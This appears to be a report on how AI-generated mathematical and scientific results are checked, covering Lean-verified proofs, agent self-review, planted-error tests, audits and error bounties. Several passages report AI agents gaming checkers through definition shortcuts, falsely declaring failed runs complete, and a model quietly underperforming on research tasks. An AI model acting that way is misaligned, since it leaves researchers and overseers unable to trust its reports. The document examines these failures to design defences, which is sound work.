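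Anthropic soon published its own refutation, also formalised in Lean. The site hosting Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts". Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible bound to make the argument easier to follow. OpenAI also arranged for three leading specialists to verify and study its proof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. A still simpler version, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), appeared a month later.

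Running a Lean proof through another kernel is like reproducing an analysis, because it tests the same argument again. A new proof is closer to a replication. Its author has to restate the theorem, which can also expose a formal statement that did not match the claim. A new proof offers less protection when it borrows steps from the old one, as a simplification usually does. OpenAI's sign error, for example, passed into two manuscripts whose authors reused a construction without checking it.

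Few results will receive this much attention. A large body of work in computer science relied on the hypothesis, so specialists had good reason to study the refutation at once. Most of the other problems in OpenAI's collection matter to far fewer people.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A reviewer who checked 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years.

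Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the conjecture? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
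| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

The Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's statement of it takes a few lines and was in the library before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

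Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out tampering with its definitions.

None of the programs found a fault, but some checks did not succeed at first. One checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers could not process one construction in the proof, but a newer version of one of them accepted it.

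The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contains no instructions for a computer to run. This matters because compiling Lean code can run other programs, which could in principle interfere with the result. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic model helped test a proof that another Anthropic model had helped write. The model only ran ordinary programs; it would be a concern if it had judged the proof itself. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest of his checks in under four minutes.

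On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. The formal proof had almost 20,000 lines for every page of Masullo's, but it was easier to verify. It is much harder to learn from, and mathematicians still have to work out why it succeeds.

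### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In early December 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts and a Lean proof intended to show that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously reshaped into a sphere can also be matched to the sphere smoothly, without creases. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere.

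The six manuscripts run to about 465 pages. OpenAI says the Lean proof takes a different route from the manuscripts, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. The Lean theorem states that an exotic sphere exists. The manuscripts also make broader claims, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, and OpenAI warns that results it has not formalised may contain problems.

According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), someone not involved in the release has built the Lean code and reported that Lean accepts the central theorem. As of 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) had begun comparing the formal statement with the conjecture but had not compiled the proof or examined the manuscripts, and OpenAI's own files listed the review status as "unchecked".

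Kim Morrison helped invent the "lasagna modules" that one of the written arguments depends on. That argument has no Lean proof yet, so Morrison (2026) jokes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has written a plan for formalising it and invited other mathematicians to correct the plan and use their AI systems to work on the missing steps.

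## Error-correcting processes for other AI-generated results

Lean cannot check claims that depend on measurements or on how people behave, and much of science consists of such claims. Journals assume that authors have already checked their work before reviewers see it. Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, argue that this assumption fails once AI agents do the research. Agents can produce results faster than the person running them can read them, so nobody has checked the work when it reaches a journal. More reviewers would not solve the problem, because the scientific community has even less time for each result than its author does.

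### The agent-swarm experiment

Gusev and Bernal Neira base this argument on their own experiment. Over a few weeks in 2026, they gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and software, and told them to make progress. They gave the agents no scientific ideas. Most of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. In five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, the agents produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts. In a sixth area, catalysis, they proposed eight programmes of laboratory work. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. One person spending three working days on each of the 53 items, which is probably too little, would need more than seven months to review them.

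Agents therefore did the first check. Under their instructions, a fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to correct any problems it found. Each draft paper went to five fresh reviewers at every stage, and the cycle repeated until no major issue remained. Some reviewers used a different company's model from the agents whose work they reviewed.

These reviews caught some major errors, though not always at the first attempt. In one project, agents wrote software that calculates bounds for optimisation problems and gives each bound a certificate, which a separate program checks. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by another agent found that the checking program had been accepting invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck. The other 81, about 30%, had no valid justification, though nobody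 showed that any of them was false. Every result had to pass a fresh agent's review, so at least one reviewer had presumably missed the problem. After repairs, a new run certified 203 bounds.

By late September, Gusev and Bernal Neira had read part of the output themselves and found no major scientific error. They acknowledge that this does not show how much of the rest is sound. They had not confirmed that the Lean statements matched the claims in the drafts, and nobody had run any of the catalysis experiments. They report that agents found every known error before a person had looked at the work. That is weak evidence that agents review better than people, because nobody had independently reviewed the same material to see what the agents missed.

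### Testing the checker with planted errors

If agents are to check results first, someone needs to measure how many errors they miss. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) faced a similar backlog after generating 1,000 economics papers with AI between January and April. They could not afford to have experts review them all, so for *Verifying the Verifiers* they listed error types, planted examples in papers and tested how well 80 combinations of model and settings caught them.

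The best checkers improved quickly. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% applies only to papers with one planted error of a kind on the list. Detection got worse when a paper contained several errors, and the checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person needed to check. Zubeldia and colleagues used different papers and errors, and the best systems in their test missed between a fifth and a third of the errors.

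A good score also becomes less informative once the people or agents producing the results can use the same checker. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results contain a serious error and the checker finds 90 of them. The producers fix those 90 and run the checker again. It now finds almost nothing, but the ten errors it cannot detect remain. Agents may also find ways to satisfy a checker without doing the work. In one research swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Whoever tests the checker should therefore keep some planted errors secret and replace them regularly.

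An AI checker's effort needs testing as well as its ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some research tasks without disclosing it, so a model that can find 99% of errors in a benchmark may not try as hard on a real manuscript. The safest test is to mix papers with planted errors into the checker's ordinary workload so that it can't tell which ones are tests. The same method would also detect human reviewers who approve papers without reading them.

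### Different models and different methods

A second model can help find errors, but its approval is easy to overrate. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of proving theorems with AI, describes using one model to attack another's claims. The attacking model raised false alarms that a person had to sort out. The author worries more about the errors it missed, since a flawed lemma that both models accept would go unnoticed. Numerical simulations were one safeguard, but each used only one random seed, so a false claim could have passed by luck.

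The earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests that models from different companies share many mistakes. Giving checkers different methods may catch more errors than giving them different models. In a test by Zubeldia and colleagues, two of the best systems, Skepthical and Claude Code, both used Claude Opus 4.7, though Skepthical also used other companies' models and retrieved the cited papers. The misrepresented citations they found in astrophysics papers were almost uncorrelated. Together, the two systems would have found about 60% of these citations, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone.

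That is still far from all of them. Both systems worked from the manuscript and published literature, so neither would have had the records needed to detect measurements that an agent had invented.

### Releasing prompts, logs, code and data

Outsiders can check much more if they have the code, data and logs behind a result. They can rerun the analysis with the code and data, and use the logs to see what the agents did, including attempts left out of the paper. Those attempts matter because agents can try many analyses with very little effort and report only the one that gave a significant result.

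An agent's own summary is not a reliable guide to whether its work succeeded. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of ten models on scientific tasks in which three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. They also report that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's checkers found nearly all the planted failures in running code when given the logs, but were worse at finding mismatches between a paper and its code.

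*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an AI research system that stores every value from its experiments in a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. A program then compares each number in the finished paper with the registry. If a number in the abstract, results or experiments section has no match, the program rejects the whole paper. This makes it hard for the writing agent to invent a result, but a number from a badly designed experiment will still pass.

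A real number can also end up attached to the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways of tracing numbers in agent-written papers to their source. Claude Opus 5.5 certified 102 numbers as traceable, and 91 of them were. When a separate matching program also had to agree, 51 of the 52 certified numbers were traceable. But this stricter rule left nearly half of the traceable numbers uncertified, and a person would have to check those.

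Producers vary a good deal in how much they release. Gusev and Bernal Neira published the agents' unedited notes, drafts, code and proofs, along with examples of their prompts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics manuscripts included the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

Even a full release may not let outsiders repeat the research from the beginning. Commercial models change and disappear, and the same prompt can produce different work on another run. Outsiders can still check the reported numbers by rerunning the saved analysis.

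### Auditing a random sample

When nobody can check everything, experts can fully check a random sample and use it to estimate the error rate in the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend doing this for results that agents have approved, publishing the error rate, and repeating the audit whenever the models change.

If experts check 60 randomly chosen results and find nothing wrong, the error rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 60 are sound is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.049. If the experts had found one error, the bound would have been about 8%.

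The calculation assumes that the experts never miss an error. If they miss half, the chance that a sampled result is wrong and they notice is only *p*/2. In that case, 60 clean results give an upper bound on *p* of about 10%, and the experts would need about 120 to bring it back to 5%. If they catch only 30% of errors, roughly the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers found planted ones, the bound from 60 results is 16%. An audit therefore needs its own planted errors to measure what share the experts catch, because the bound depends on that share.

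Checking 60 results at three days each would take 180 working days, longer than checking all 53 items from the agent-swarm experiment, so sampling saves time only with larger collections. Checking all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts at that pace would take one person more than eight years. Checking a sample of 60 would take well under a year, but even if the sample contained no errors, about 33 of the manuscripts could still be wrong. A reader who wants to rely on a specific manuscript would still need someone to check it.

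The sample also has to come from a complete list of results. If a company chooses which results to show the experts, or quietly drops the doubtful ones first, the bound does not apply to the rest. It also does not apply to the next model or to another field.

A few audits of AI-generated results already exist, though not all used random samples. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project in which AI screened 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct, and only 13 of those counted as meaningful. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows how misleading a count of unchecked solutions can be. A narrower audit of another system found no invented references among the 1,814 in 49 AI-written papers. Checking that many was practical because looking up a reference takes little time, but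 a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for.

### Paying people to find errors

A random audit gives each result the same chance of being checked, while paying people to find errors can direct extra effort at results that many people rely on. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays people to find scientific errors, as software companies pay outsiders to find bugs. Its leader, the psychologist Malte Elson, thinks science relies too much on chance to find errors. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives the example of a well-known economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, whose errors might never have been found if Thomas Herndon had not tried to reproduce it.

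ERROR selects influential papers, mainly in psychology, and pays experts to check the code, data and citations. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that a reviewer who finds nothing receives at least $285, and one who finds significant errors receives more than $1,000. A reviewer who recommends retracting the paper receives a further $2,835. The authors must agree to the review and are also paid.

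The basic fee matters because errors may be rare. If one result in 20 had a serious error and the only reward were $1,000 for finding it, even a perfect checker would earn an average of $50 per result. Few experts would spend three days checking a result for that. A fee that does not depend on the outcome also gives checkers less reason to exaggerate minor problems. ERROR still pays more for more serious errors, so the programme's staff decide how serious each one is.

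The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes the first completed review, from May 2024. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa that included a survey of earlier studies. Poldrack rechecked a tenth of those studies and found a coding mistake in a figure, some missed papers and some wrongly copied values. None of these errors affected the paper's results.

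Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study in the survey. They found more mistakes and introduced new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error somewhere and never caught it. The journal's editor decided that the errors did not warrant a correction. So the review found mistakes that peer review had missed, but the journal did not tell its readers about them. One review can't show whether paid reviewers find more serious errors than volunteers would.

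The University of Bern's *ERROR* lists a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs for the four years to January 2028. The programme plans to check over 100 papers, which works out to at most about 2,500 francs per paper. At that price, checking the 53 items from the agent-swarm experiment would cost about 130,000 francs, far more than the subscriptions that produced them. Elson, Hussey and colleagues point out in *ERЯOR* that a fair comparison must also count the cost of missed errors, such as grants for research that builds on a flawed result.

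Payment could also attract many false reports, since AI can write a plausible criticism as easily as a plausible paper. ERROR limits this risk by choosing its reviewers. An open scheme might have to require a deposit, or accept only errors that are quick to confirm, such as a failed calculation.

Rewards can also encourage scientists to correct the record. The Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit behind Retraction Watch, has created a $2,500 award for scientists who find an error and take steps to correct it. Winners need a nomination from someone else, so the award probably affects fewer people than a regular payment would.

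### Tracing the results that depend on an error

Once someone finds an error, a public withdrawal record should warn people who have already used the result, as well as people who look it up. Journals do this badly. Many systematic reviews still include retracted trials. AI agents could make the problem worse because they can build on a faulty result within hours.

OpenAI's mathematics release has a public change history that includes its three withdrawals. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents kept the old records when they withdrew the claim about 269 bounds, so readers can see what changed. Neither example shows that readers of later work would receive a warning.

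An error-correcting process for AI-generated results would need a list, for each result, of the earlier results it relies on. If a result failed, a program could use these lists to find everything that depends on it and mark those results as unconfirmed until someone checked them. For example, four other manuscripts in OpenAI's release cite its result on the zeros of the zeta function. All four would have needed checking if that result had failed, though the risk in this case is small because the result has a Lean proof.

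Ordinary citations don't reliably show which results depend on others. A paper may cite a result only as background, so its conclusions still hold if that result is wrong, or it may use a faulty method without citing the source. Producers would have to record what each result depends on while doing the work, which AI agents could probably do with little extra effort. The record would also need a way to remove a warning that a result depends on a faulty one, since a different argument may still support it.

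### New experiments

Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents considered more than 30 directions in catalysis and ranked four laboratory programmes. They also reanalysed published data and found that a water-repelling polymer was associated with about 1.9 times the output in one fuel-making process. Other agents could check that calculation, but only laboratory work could show whether the effect holds under new conditions or whether a new catalyst works.

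Laboratories have already tested some AI designs. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which AI agents designed small antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19 and human researchers validated them in a laboratory. Ideally, a laboratory that did not help produce the claim would run such tests, set the criterion for success beforehand, and publish the result either way.

If agents generate many unlikely ideas, a large share of their positive results could be false, so a second laboratory would need to repeat the tests that came out positive.

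Testing every proposal would be far too expensive in most fields, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. If the agents choose, their selection should be audited in the same way as their results, with laboratories testing a few randomly chosen rejects to see what the agents overlooked. Automated laboratories could reduce the cost, but existing ones work with particular equipment and a fixed objective.

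### Who answers for a result

Most of these processes require someone's cooperation, often from the people with the least to gain if an error comes to light.

| Process | Main cost | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-error tests | Making new errors for each field and model | Nobody's, if the checker is public |
| Several kinds of checker | Sorting out false alarms | Nobody's, if the manuscript is public |
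| Release of logs, code and data | Preparing the files | The producer |
| Random audits | Expert time | The producer, for a complete list of results |
| Payment for errors | Fees and judging disputes | A funder, and under ERROR the authors |
| Withdrawal records | Tracking which results depend on which | Whoever publishes the result |
| New experiments | Staff, materials and equipment | An independent laboratory |

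A human author who publishes a serious error can lose reputation, grants or a job, but a model has none of these to lose. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured error rate is a firmer basis for trust than reputation, which people rarely check against anything. This is a good argument for using error rates to decide how far to trust a model. But a low error rate does not oblige anyone to answer critics or correct mistakes, so a person or an institution still has to be responsible for doing both.

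Journals already require a human author who answers for the work and do not accept AI tools as authors. But Gusev and Bernal Neira write that if the named author has not read the work, the result is "a signature rather than a safeguard". In their own release of AI agents' output, they take full responsibility for how they describe the output, but their assessments apply only to the claims they have reviewed. They expect errors in the unreviewed claims to damage their reputations anyway.

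Whether anyone can force a withdrawal depends mostly on where the result appears. A journal editor can retract a paper even if its authors object. When a company posts results on its own site, critics can publish objections but usually can't make the company remove anything. OpenAI acted within a day on the three faulty manuscripts, and a company that wants mathematicians to trust its models has good reason to act quickly. It may have less reason when an error is disputed or the result has brought it a lot of publicity. In September OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study, to advise it on assessing and communicating results. An advisory group could recommend a withdrawal but would need a stronger mandate to order one.

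Gusev and Bernal Neira propose labelling every result as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling or reviewed by a person. A named person or institution could then vouch for the label, and an outside auditor could test whether it was accurate. Vouching for the label is easier than vouching for work they can't fully check, and readers would still have someone to hold responsible.

Authors may be reluctant to use such labels. Across 13 experiments that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who said nothing. If only AI users have to explain how they checked their work, some will hide that they used AI. Journals could avoid creating that incentive by asking every author the same questions about what they checked and how.
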